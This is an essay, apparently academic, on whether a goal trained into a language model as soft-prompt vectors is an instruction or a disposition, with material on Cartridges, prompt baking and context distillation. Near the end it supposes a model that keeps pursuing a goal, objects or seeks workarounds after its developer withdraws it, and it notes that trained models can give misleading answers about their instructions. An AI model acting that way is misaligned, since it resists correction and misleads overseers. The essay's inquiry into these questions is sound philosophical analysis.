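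More recent programs, often called reflective prompt optimisers, use a language model to review failed attempts, explain what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. For the energy-saving model, one might produce "Answer the question first. Then suggest one change that would use less gas or electricity, even if the user pays nothing for either." As with AutoPrompt, no person wrote this prompt, and it was kept because it scored well. But anybody can say what it means, and the model can process it like any other sentence. If a developer read it and put it in a system prompt, few people would hesitate to call it an instruction.

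| | Sentence written by the developer | String found by AutoPrompt | Text from a reflective optimiser | Energy-saving vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Developer | Developer, through a score | Developer, who can read and adopt the text | Developer, through a loss |
| Content settled by the message | Yes | No | Yes | Not so far as anyone can tell |
| Uptake | Usually | Unknown | Usually | Unknown |
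| Refusal | Possible | Possible, but the search tends to remove it | Possible, but the search tends to remove it | Possible at first, but training tends to remove it |

An instruction doesn't have to be made of words either, as the policeman's wave shows. And having a human author isn't enough to make something an instruction. If somebody copies out the string about widgets by hand, a person has written it, but it is no more an instruction than it was before.

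A developer can find and correct a mistake in the reflective optimiser's text by reading it, which isn't practical with the string or the vectors. Suppose the optimiser had seen only conversations in which saving energy also saves money, and wrote "suggest one change that would lower the user's bills". The developer could replace "lower the user's bills" with "use less energy" before any tenant asked about a heater.

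## The case for calling it a disposition

Nobody can correct the energy-saving vectors by reading them, so in that respect they are more like a habit than a text. They also came from repeated training on examples, and they turn every conversation to the same subject. This suggests a second argument:

1. A stable pattern of response that comes from training is a trained disposition.
2. The energy-saving vectors come from training, and they make a model respond in a stable pattern.
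3. So the goal of saving energy is a trained disposition.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't specify what has the disposition. Fragility clearly belongs to the glass, but the tendency to talk about energy might belong to the frozen model, the file of vectors or the two together, and the argument works better for some of these than for others.

### Glasses, packing material and live wires

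A disposition has a stimulus and a manifestation, and usually also what McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls a causal basis, such as the properties of a fragile glass that make it shatter. For the energy-saving model, the stimulus is a message on any subject, the manifestation is a reply that ends up discussing energy, and the causal basis includes both the frozen weights and the vectors. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so a model could have this disposition before anyone writes to it.

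The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with the obvious definition that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in those circumstances. One difficulty is that another object can prevent the response. A glass in thick packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it seems just as fragile as before. Philosophers call the packing material a mask.

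A user who writes "please don't mention energy" may only be masking the model's tendency to mention it. A researcher can check by removing the request and seeing whether the tendency returns. OpenAI's added line about goblins was a mask, because the habit returned when users deleted the line. Deleting the energy-saving vectors is more like melting down a fragile glass, since it removes part of the tendency's causal basis. The vectors themselves mask the frozen model's own tendency to answer a question about lentils with a recipe and stop there, because that tendency doesn't show while they are attached and returns intact when they are removed.

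Another difficulty involves a dead wire and a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the obvious definition counts it as live all along, though most people would call it dead until the device acts. A server that attaches the energy-saving vectors only when the right customer writes is similar. The frozen model would talk about energy if that customer wrote to it, so by the obvious definition it has the disposition even with no vectors attached.

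The philosopher David Lewis proposed a stricter definition. To have a disposition, a thing must already have an intrinsic property, one that doesn't depend on its surroundings, which would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. The dead wire has no such property, and neither does the frozen model, whose weights on their own turn a question about lentils into a recipe. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the obvious definition, and their defence implies that the wire is live while the device is attached. If they are right, the frozen model can gain or lose the disposition when somebody edits the server's settings, without any change to its weights.

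### Whose disposition it is

The frozen model was always disposed to steer conversations towards energy *given these vectors*. It had that disposition on the day its makers finished the weights, before anyone trained the vectors. But it is also disposed to talk about water given some other vectors, and to avoid the subject of energy given others again. A file of twenty vectors holds 81,920 numbers of 16 bits each, so the number of possible files is

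$$2^{81{,}920 \times 16} = 2^{1{,}310{,}720} \approx 10^{394{,}566}$$

The frozen model has a conditional disposition for each of these files, although most of the files would presumably produce nonsense. Training found a file of vectors that leads the model to reply about energy, but it created none of these dispositions.

Only the frozen model with the vectors attached has the plain disposition to talk about energy when a user writes. Similarly, a player piano plays whatever roll of punched paper somebody puts in. Nobody would say that an empty one tends to play waltzes, but one with a waltz roll loaded plays the waltz whenever somebody works the pedals.

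The file of vectors also has a kind of disposition. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noticed that a key could lose its disposition to open a front door if somebody changed the lock, even though the key stayed the same. The file would likewise lose its effect if the developer moved to a different frozen model. Some philosophers answer that the key only ever had a disposition to open a certain type of lock, and that it keeps this disposition. McKitrick argues that many genuine dispositions, such as weight, visibility and vulnerability, do depend on surroundings. But even if the file has such a disposition, it is a disposition to change how a model replies, since the file itself doesn't reply.

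A critic could object that this reasoning would also deny dispositions to fine-tuned models. A computer with the software for a Llama network but no weights is disposed to talk about energy if given the right weights, and to do many other things if given others. Yet nobody concludes that fine-tuning gives a model no dispositions, because we count the weights as part of the thing that has the dispositions. We can treat the vectors the same way, as long as they and the frozen model stay together well enough to count as one thing.

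On a busy server, the energy-saving vectors may be attached only for the five seconds it takes to write a reply, before the poetry vectors replace them. During those seconds the model and vectors together have the disposition to bring up energy, as a soap bubble is fragile for as long as it lasts, but this isn't much of a standing tendency. The service lasts longer. It consists of the frozen model, the file that stores the vectors, and the rule that attaches the file whenever a customer of the energy adviser writes. Because the file and the rule are part of the service, it meets Lewis's stricter definition even when nobody is writing. If the rule instead picked one of a hundred files at random for each message, the service would bring up energy only about one time in a hundred, though the model would still do so reliably while the energy-saving vectors were attached.

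At the other extreme, a manufacturer might build the weights and the vectors into the chip of a kitchen speaker, with no way to separate them. Everyone who talks to the speaker would hear about energy for as long as it worked. This speaker would clearly have a trained disposition, even though its chip does the same arithmetic as the server.

The frozen network inside the speaker still doesn't have the plain disposition. Lewis held that intrinsic duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The network in the speaker is a duplicate of one that writes sonnets on a server, so any difference in tendency must belong to the larger systems around them. The argument therefore shows that training gave the speaker or the service a disposition, but it doesn't show that training gave one to the model, if "the model" means the frozen network.

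### What training explains and what the question explains

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The explanation for that is the structuring cause, the work of the person who connected the thermostat. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

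| System | Structuring cause | Triggering cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Someone connected it to the heater | The temperature falls |
| Cursor | Hardware and programming | Someone moves the mouse |
| Frozen model with vectors attached | Training of the vectors | The question about lentils |
| Frozen model alone | Original training of the weights | The vectors and the question arrive |

If we treat the frozen model and the vectors as one system, the vectors are like the wire between the thermostat and the heater, because training put them in place and the question triggers their effect. If we consider the frozen model alone, the vectors are an outside input and part of the trigger. Ludwig points out that what counts as a structuring cause depends on the effect and the background condition we have in mind, so we can't use Dretske's distinction to decide where the model ends. Being a structuring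 cause also isn't enough alone to distinguish a disposition from an instruction, because a developer who types a sentence about energy into the system prompt is also a structuring cause of the reply about lentils.

Dretske used the distinction to explain how reasons can cause behaviour. On his account, an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over some movement because of what the state indicates about the world. This makes reasons depend on a learning history. Ludwig objects that we could explain the actions of a person who had existed for only five minutes by citing the person's reasons, even though the person would have no such history.

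A disposition doesn't depend on how it came about. If a random number generator happened to produce the same 81,920 numbers as training did, the frozen model with those numbers attached would steer conversations in the same way. The word "trained" therefore describes only where the vectors came from, not what the system would do.

### When a disposition would be a desire

A model can have a goal, in the minimal sense used so far, without wanting anything. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) distinguishes three accounts of what is essential to wanting: it leads to action, involves pleasure, or makes reward-based learning possible. A model's replies can't settle whether it feels pleasure, because it can write that it is delighted whatever is going on inside it. The other two accounts are easier to apply.

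The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that in the simplest action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The energy-saving model would then desire to talk about energy. But the theory also implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, since she is disposed to do it.

Many philosophers therefore add a role for belief. A creature desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to get that thing. If Janet wants a mango, she is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. Ludwig makes a similar point about beliefs. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else they believe and want.

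If the energy-saving model only mentions gas bills, its tendency is closer to a stutter than to a desire. It would be more like a desire if the model also passed the tests with the office heating and the user's lights. Even then, passing would show a desire only if the model had beliefs that could combine with the desire.

A variant of the action-based theory defines desires by their function of producing certain actions. Vectors have a function in roughly this sense, because training selected them for their effect on replies. But that function is to make replies like the examples more probable, so if the examples hardly separate saving energy from saving money, the function is just as unclear. The vectors would also fulfill it completely even if users read the replies about insulation and never insulated their lofts.

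The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested that a person desires something if the thought of it keeps coming back in a favourable light and directs the person's attention to reasons for it. The energy-saving model seems to fit this description because its replies keep coming back to energy and giving reasons to save it, but the replies are evidence of thoughts only if the model has thoughts. Attention in a transformer is also a way of averaging vectors, which may have little to do with the kind of attention Scanlon means.

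Learning-based theories of desire are less favourable. For Dretske, a basic desire for a result is a tendency to link a situation to a movement when the movement brings that result. For example, if getting food makes a rat more likely to press a lever whenever a light is on, the rat desires food. Prompt training strengthens a response when it better matches the example replies, whether or not it saves energy. Once training ends, the vectors are fixed and no more links form.

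Schroeder's own reward-based theory holds that desiring something means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A developer could come closer to this by training the vectors with a reward that depended on an estimate of the energy each reply would save. But the representation would be in the program that calculates the reward, and the finished model would run without that program. Perhaps the finished model could still learn within a conversation, by doing more of whatever the user reports has cut the household's energy use. A researcher would have to show that a representation of saved energy was driving the change, rather than just the user's enthusiasm.

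According to the encyclopedia, learning-based theories are likely to seem outlandish at first, because they imply that a creature could have desires even if it can neither move nor feel. They also imply that no fine-tuned model has desires once its learning has stopped. So they don't support treating a goal in the weights as a desire but the same goal in the vectors as something less.

### Otto's notebook

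Someone who thinks the goal belongs to the model could argue that a mind can extend beyond the network. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If the notebook can be part of Otto's mind, vectors in the context slot might be part of the model's mind.

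They liken the notebook to memory because Otto relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds. The vectors in the kitchen speaker meet these standards well, since they are always there, their effects reach every layer and nothing checks them first. The vectors on the busy server meet them less well because they are usually absent.

Otto also wrote the information down because he had accepted it. The frozen model never accepted the vectors, as if somebody had written in Otto's notebook while he slept. But Clark and Chalmers doubt that past acceptance is essential, since a person might acquire a belief because somebody tampered with their memory.

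Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001). They hold that a thing doesn't become part of a mind by being closely connected to one. Their later example is a pencil, which doesn't think that two and two make four just because a mathematician is using it. They also require mental states to have content that doesn't come from convention, and the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention. This second objection also applies to a written system prompt, but less clearly to trained vectors. Nobody agreed on what their numbers should mean, so any content they have comes from how they work in the network.

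In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert argues that human memory has detailed features that notebooks lack, such as old associations interfering with learning new ones. He finds it simpler to say that people think with the help of notebooks. The vectors resemble what surrounds them more than a notebook does, because the network processes them in the same way as the rest of its context. But that also makes them like the user's text, which few people would count as part of the model's mind.

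Even if the extended-mind argument succeeds, it doesn't favour a disposition over an instruction. Otto's notebook contains sentences, so if the vectors count as part of the model, a permanent sentence in the system prompt would too. The notebook also supplies a belief to Otto, who already wants to go to a museum, whereas the vectors would have to supply the desire.

### Goals in prompts

Recent philosophy of AI deals mostly with chatbots and agents whose goals are written in text, so it has to be extended to cover trained vectors. Murray Shanahan treats chatbots as playing roles. His *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates many possible characters at once. On this view, a system prompt about energy narrows the range to characters who care about energy, and the goal belongs to the character. Trained vectors could narrow the range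 in the same way without describing a character.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan urges caution about taking a chatbot's "beliefs" literally, partly because we can't ask a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water. Less caution is needed as a system gains the ability to see, fetch web pages and run programs. For needs and desires, Shanahan suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing a role and really having the attitude. By that standard, we would have more reason to attribute a desire to a kitchen speaker that remembers its household for years than to a server that swaps vectors every few seconds, whether their goals came from a sentence or from training.

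Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini are more willing to attribute desires. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they conclude that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires. Language agents are systems that call a language model repeatedly and keep memories and goals in a separate store. In one well-known example, 25 of them inhabit a simulated town. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and collected their suggestions. The model behind it remembered nothing between calls, so the software put the goal into the prompt each time. As with the energy-saving service, the lasting goal therefore belongs to the whole system rather than to the network.

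Their argument applies to vectors better under some theories than others. Representationalism, the view of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, explains desires as internal representations that cause behaviour in the right way. A written goal fits this easily because it is a sentence the agent stores, but it is much less certain that vectors represent anything. Dispositionalism requires only the right tendencies in behaviour and thought, so it treats written goals and vectors the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that a psychofunctionalist, who expects a mind to work inside much as a human one does, may refuse to attribute desires in either case. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they stress that language agents store their goals in a form that people can read, an advantage that vectors lack.

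They add a condition to exclude puppets. Something has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does, as a puppeteer's explain a marionette's movements. The energy-saving model passes this test as easily as a language agent does, because the developer never thought about most of the replies it will write.

Patrick Butlin accepts that many language agents are agents but doubts that they have desires. According to Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides on the dispute, Butlin's test for agency is whether a system responds to information about its goals by changing itself to pursue them better over several steps. Learning which output goes with which input isn't enough. Training vectors on example replies is that kind of learning, so any agency in the energy-saving model would have to come from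 the frozen network or the software around it.

Butlin uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn to show that desire requires more than agency. Radioman has a state that makes him turn on radios, but he sees nothing good about having them on, and the state is unconnected to his other concerns. Butlin argues that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together. The inhabitants of the simulated town fail the second condition because designers fixed their goals, so they can reflect on their memories but can't revise what they are trying to do.

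The energy-saving model looks much like Radioman. A developer chose its goal, and training adjusted twenty vectors but changed nothing else to fit. If the training conversations made an exception for a newborn baby, they would connect the goal to at least one other concern. The model might still fail Butlin's second condition, since it was frozen and would have had no way to revise the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that this asks too much, because many human desires, such as thirst, are unchosen and few people can revise them.

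We can describe the behaviour without settling this dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that chatbots are quasi-agents with quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it has a real one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-desires are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cross the flat. By this standard, the energy-saving model plainly has one too.

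Congdon objects that a single prompt can turn a chatbot into a villain and reverse its quasi-beliefs, so "quasi-belief" describes a prediction from context more than a state of mind. Training vectors to keep their effect under contrary prompts would partly answer this objection, because the behaviour would then survive a change of context. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises a problem that such training wouldn't solve. A language model learned its behaviour from people's words, whereas an animal in pain didn't learn to show pain by imitating others. The energy-saving vectors came from replies by an assistant that seemed to care about saving energy, so imitation would explain the model's apparent concern even if it lasted for years.

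Chalmers also identifies the quasi-agent that has the goal as a thread, a series of computations in which each step receives the conversation so far. It isn't the model, because the weights by themselves do nothing, and it isn't a particular machine, because a conversation can move between machines. By this account, two customers of the energy adviser are talking to two quasi-agents, each with its own quasi-desire to save energy.

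Chalmers thinks a thread can survive a switch to a different model, so it should also survive losing its vectors. If the server removes them after the tenth message, the customer is still talking to the same quasi-agent, even if it stops recommending pan lids.

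## The same goal as text, as a trained prefix and as changed weights

Neither account fully fits the energy-saving vectors, because they lack much of what makes a sentence an instruction, and the tendency they produce belongs to the frozen model and the vectors together. To see which differences matter, a developer could start with a plain instruction, "Whatever the user asks about, bring the conversation round to saving energy", and change one feature at a time until the goal is in the model's weights. Engineers already have a technique for each change, though they developed most of these techniques to save memory or computing time.

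### From words to stored numbers

The sentence is about fifteen tokens long, and the network first looks up an embedding for each one. The developer can do this in advance and supply the embeddings directly, which for Llama 3 8B means a table of about 61,000 numbers. The replies stay the same because the rest of the calculation is the same. The table has the format of a soft prompt, but nobody has trained it, and anyone with the model's vocabulary embeddings can match each row to its token and read the sentence.

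The developer can also run the model over the sentence once and save the keys and values from all 32 layers. This store, known as a KV cache, contains

$$15 \times 32 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 983{,}040$$

numbers, or about 2 megabytes. Servers routinely keep such stores so that they don't have to process a system prompt again for every user. The store has the format of a prefix, and apart from rounding the replies are again the same. Someone with the model can still recover the sentence by working out the first layer's values for every token in the vocabulary and looking for the matches.

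When the model processes the user's text, it uses the typed sentence only through these keys and values. So if the typed sentence was an instruction, the stored one seems to be one too, and a file of numbers can be an instruction.

### Gradient steps from a sentence

The developer can now train the stored keys and values as a prefix on the 5,000 example conversations. Starting from real words is normal practice because it usually makes training easier. Li and Liang add that it suits their aim of preserving the original model as far as possible. The starting words can also remain detectable after training. When Lester and colleagues started a vector from the embedding of an answer word, that word was often still among the vector's nearest neighbours.

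Adam, a common optimiser, moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. At Li and Liang's usual rate of 0.00005, one step would change a number close to 1 so little that saving it in two bytes would round it back to its old value. If every step went in the same direction, 100 steps could move a number by about 0.005 and 10,000 steps by about 0.5, though in practice many would partly cancel.

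Training changes the vectors only because the example replies differ from what the sentence already produces. If the developer trained the vectors to reproduce the sentence's effect, the loss would be zero from the start and the vectors would stay the same.

After one training step, someone could still recover the sentence from the prefix, and it would describe what the prefix does. After 10,000 steps, the sentence might still be recoverable, but it would no longer be good evidence of what the prefix does, because a soft prompt can work well even when its nearest words are about something else.

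### What training does to a stored text

The best evidence of how training changes a stored text comes from Cartridges, which are trained keys and values that replace long documents. Keeping a long document in context takes a lot of memory. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. To reduce this, *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) saved the keys and values of only the first part of a document and trained them, with the model frozen, to represent the whole document.

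They first trained the store to predict the document's text. The model could then reproduce the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than with the full document, but it answered other kinds of question badly. Similarly, a prefix trained to recite the sentence about saving energy might not make a model bring up energy.

Their solution was to give the model a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and have it generate a question about the passage and an answer. Training then adjusts the store so that the model, using the store instead of the passage, gives each token of this conversation the same probability as it did with the passage. On long-document tests, the resulting Cartridges performed as well as the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average, and the server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Training one for a Llama model with 8 billion weights takes about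 half an hour on eight H100 chips. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

Cartridges keep some of the convenience of text because they can be combined without further training. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate Cartridges on the annual reports of companies such as Pepsi and AMD, put two side by side, and got coherent answers to questions that needed information from both reports.

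Training changes a store's values much more than its keys. In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) compared saved versions of a Cartridge at 96-step intervals over a 3,072-step run and found that the values often turned ten times as far as the keys. Diaz then trained two Cartridges, one on patients' medical records and the other on a financial report, starting both from the Wikipedia article on gradients. Replacing the medical Cartridge's keys with the financial one's reduced Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers about the patients only from 76 to 68 out of 200. The keys are not fully interchangeable, though, because the model had answered only 34 of those 68 questions correctly before the swap.

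A prefix that started as an article about gradients ended up storing medical records, so a prefix's contents after training need not match its starting text. In the energy-saving prefix, the keys might likewise stay close to those of the original sentence while the values come to hold information that wasn't in it, such as the invented electricity tariff.

Training can also make a store harder to ignore. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) gave models a Cartridge for one document and then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. The models did worse than with no document. They were also more likely than models given the full text to invent a quotation from the document or treat it as the source of the answer. Smaller stores made by selecting some of the document's original keys and values interfered much less, but were less useful for questions about the document.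 Both kinds of store occupy the same place, so the difference comes from training.

Laguna and colleagues also put a request before each question to use the document only if it was relevant. This reduced the intrusions in some settings but didn't reliably improve accuracy. If the same happened with the energy-saving prefix, a user's request to drop the subject would work less well after 10,000 steps than before training, which would make the prefix less like an instruction. But the experiment used a document rather than a goal, and it compared Cartridges with and without the request, so it doesn't show how well the request would have worked on the untrained text.

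The intrusions seem to come mainly from gaps in the training data. Laguna and colleagues added general conversations in which the Cartridge had to leave the model's usual behaviour unchanged. Even at only 1% of the training tokens, these conversations made the problem much smaller.

A prefix can also start from random numbers instead of a sentence. This works badly if the developer trains the keys and values directly. On a five-option multiple-choice test about medical records, Eyuboglu and colleagues got 29.9% with random numbers, 51.3% with the keys and values of random words, and 55.3% with those of the document's opening. If the developer uses Li and Liang's extra network, a prefix that started from random numbers may still make the model steer conversations towards energy as reliably as one that started from the sentence.

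### Training the sentence into the weights

The developer can also remove everything from the context slot and put the sentence's effect into the weights. In context distillation, the frozen model with the sentence in its context acts as a teacher, and a copy without the sentence learns to give the same probabilities. If $u$ is the sentence, $x$ a user's message and $y$ a reply, training looks for new weights $\theta'$ that minimise

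$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid u, x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. Suppose that at some point in a reply about lentils the teacher gives "gas" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1. Treating all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

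$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.75$$

If training raises the student's probability to 0.5, the divergence falls to about 0.02. Cartridges use the same kind of objective, but training adjusts a prefix instead of the weights.

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, did this with a LoRA in as little as five minutes. When they trained in worked examples for six sets of problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning, the new model scored within 1.4 percentage points of the original model given the examples in its context. They also trained in a news report about the arrest of Telegram's founder, and the model could then answer indirect questions about it. *When Context Returns* (2026) trains all the weights instead, using 100 steps for each system prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student write the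 replies, so that training corrects the student's own mistakes.

Cartridges and distilled weights can share an objective, so researchers can compare a prefix fairly with a weight change. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a prefix and a LoRA on the same material. As they made the LoRA larger, the model's score on a test of unrelated general knowledge fell from 54.7 to 45.3, while the score with a prefix fell only from 54.7 to 54.3. Laguna and colleagues later found more damage from Cartridges, using other models and a wider range of tests, but they did not test LoRA. Both changes can therefore affect answers to unrelated questions, and the prefix may do so less.

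Distilled weights may follow the original sentence more closely than a prefix trained on example conversations. The training conversations in the earlier example hardly distinguished saving energy from saving money, but the sentence does. A teacher model that applies the sentence correctly can pass on that distinction, provided the practice conversations include cases where it matters. The developer also still has the sentence to check disputed replies against.

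Distillation can copy what the model says about its instructions. When asked about them, the teacher, which has the sentence in its context, may say that it has to bring up energy. If the practice conversations include that question, the student will learn the same answer, though its own context contains no such instruction. Asking a model what it has been told to do therefore can't show whether it is reading an instruction or repeating a trained answer.

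### One fixed change for every question

One can also calculate a weight change from the sentence without gradient descent. Replacing a prompt exactly requires a different change for every token, which makes the exact replacement useless as a permanent edit. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) instead look for one change that works as well as possible across a set of examples.

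For each example $i$, let $a_i$ be the attention output without the prompt and $\delta_i$ the difference the prompt makes. If $W$ is the original weight table, the fixed change $\Delta$ minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta a_i - W\delta_i \rVert^2$$

The prefix in the earlier single-number example turned 8 into 7, 4 into 5, and 8 into 7.6. With an original weight of 1, the best single change is

$$\Delta = \frac{8(-1) + 4(1) + 8(-0.4)}{8^2 + 4^2 + 8^2} = \frac{-7.2}{144} = -0.05$$

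so the outputs become 7.6, 3.8 and 7.6. One is exactly right. Another moves in the right direction but not far enough, and 4 becomes smaller when it should have become larger. The fixed change has lost the prefix's ability to respond differently to different queries.

The full method also adds a fixed vector, the average of the differences, and corrects every layer in turn. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, the amount lost varied widely between tasks.

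| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed change |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry in an invented list of 32 | 100% | 91% |

When Mazzawi and colleagues reworded the questions about the list, accuracy with the fixed change fell to 42.7%. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the change was too closely tied to the wording of the examples. For most tasks they calculated the change from only a handful of examples, so more varied ones might help. An energy-saving version could work for questions about cooking but fail when a user asked for a sonnet, even though the original sentence covers "whatever the user asks about".

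### Where a boundary could go

The table compares the versions of the goal on the four features from the opening section.

| Version of the goal | Where it sits | How it got there | Readable content | Whose goal it is, on the usual view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence as tokens | Context slot | Someone wrote it | Yes | The author's |
| Its embeddings | Context slot | Someone wrote it | Yes, with the vocabulary | The author's |
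| Its stored keys and values | Context slot | Someone wrote it and the frozen model processed it | Yes, with the model | The author's |
| After 1 gradient step | Context slot | As above, with a tiny adjustment | Yes, with the model | The author's |
| After 100 steps | Context slot | Partly writing, partly gradient descent | Perhaps, but less reliable | Unclear |
| After 10,000 steps | Context slot | Mostly gradient descent | Not on its face | No usual view |
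| Prefix trained from random numbers | Context slot | Gradient descent on examples | Not on its face | No usual view |
| Weights trained to imitate the sentence | Weights | Someone wrote it and gradient descent copied its effect | Not from the weights | The model's |
| Fixed change calculated from the sentence | Weights | Someone wrote it and a formula approximated its effect | Not from the weights | The model's |

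One could argue that no boundary exists. If the stored sentence is an instruction, a single gradient step changes it too little to make it anything else. The same is true of every later step, so the prefix is still an instruction after 10,000 steps. But someone who is sure that the trained prefix isn't an instruction can apply the same reasoning backwards and conclude that the stored sentence isn't one either.

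Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. The usual lesson is that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary. Day and night are different even though nobody can name the exact second when one becomes the other. So the lack of a special gradient step doesn't show that the typed sentence and the fully trained prefix are the same kind of thing.

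A goal can also move from the context into the weights gradually. Bhargava and colleagues trained a model to imitate the effect of a prompt that told it always to be sad. Its replies became steadily gloomier, and stopping early produced what they call a "half-baked" model. A developer could train the energy sentence into the weights this way while gradually weakening its stored keys and values. Lowering all of the prefix's match scores by 2.3 cuts its unnormalized attention weights to a tenth, so a prefix that had half the attention would be left with about 9%. If the two changes stayed in balance, the replies would hardly change as the goal moved from the context to the weights.

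Vagueness is therefore a weak objection to drawing a line. A stronger one is that the four features don't change together. The stored sentence is a file of numbers, but someone wrote it. The prefix trained from random numbers is in the context slot, but nobody wrote it. The distilled weights are furthest from the sentence in location, but they may preserve its distinction between energy and money better than the trained prefix does. The position of a single line therefore depends on which feature one decides matters.

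### Two questions instead of one

A third position is that a goal can involve an instruction, a disposition, both, or neither, because the two terms describe different things. Someone gives an instruction by communicating what they want to a recipient who can understand it, and a system has a disposition if it tends to behave in a certain way under certain conditions.

With the sentence in Llama's system prompt, the developer has told the model what to do and the model with that prompt tends to do it, so the goal is both an instruction and a disposition. If the developer instead writes that elderly users should turn off their heating in winter, and the model refuses, there is an instruction but no disposition. A prefix trained from random numbers may give the system a disposition without communicating anything. After only ten training steps, such a prefix would probably do neither, because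 it would still be little more than noise.

This also explains why history matters for whether something is an instruction but not for whether it is a disposition. A perfect forgery of a banknote has the same paper and ink as a real one, but it isn't money because the bank never issued it. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the stored keys and values of the energy sentence, the model would have the same disposition as if someone had typed the sentence, but nobody would have given it an instruction.

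An instruction and a disposition can together explain the same behavior, even though we often ask whether a person did something because of an order or out of habit. A glass breaks both because somebody dropped it and because it is fragile. Similarly, Bhargava and colleagues put a prompt back in front of a model that already had it in its weights. On some tests the model did better than with the prompt alone, so the text and the trained tendency both contributed.

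The objection is harder to answer when it comes to responsibility. A clerk who shreds documents on a manager's orders is in a different position from one who does it on a whim, and the answer "both" may not help a court decide whom to blame. For the energy-saving model, the label makes little difference, because the developer chose the goal and put it into use, whether by typing a sentence, training a prefix or changing the weights. If the model gives a tenant bad advice, what the developer intended, tested and could have foreseen matters more. A written sentence is better evidence of intention than a file of vectors, but that affects proof rather than responsibility.

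The label would matter more if the system could be responsible or could want things. Someone who saves energy only because an employer asked may want to please the employer and not care about energy. Calling the behaviour both an instruction and a disposition leaves open whether the person wants to save energy or to please the employer, and anyone who cares about that person's interests needs to know.

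The difference should appear if the developer adds a true message saying that the company no longer wants conversations to turn to energy. A model that had been following an instruction should stop, while one that wanted to save energy might object or look for another way to save it. With the trained prefix, the model might keep recommending pan lids, because none of the prefix's training conversations included a change of mind. With the distilled weights, it might stop at once if the practice conversations included such messages, since the teacher would have stopped in them. Even a goal in the weights can therefore respond to a change in what the developer wants.
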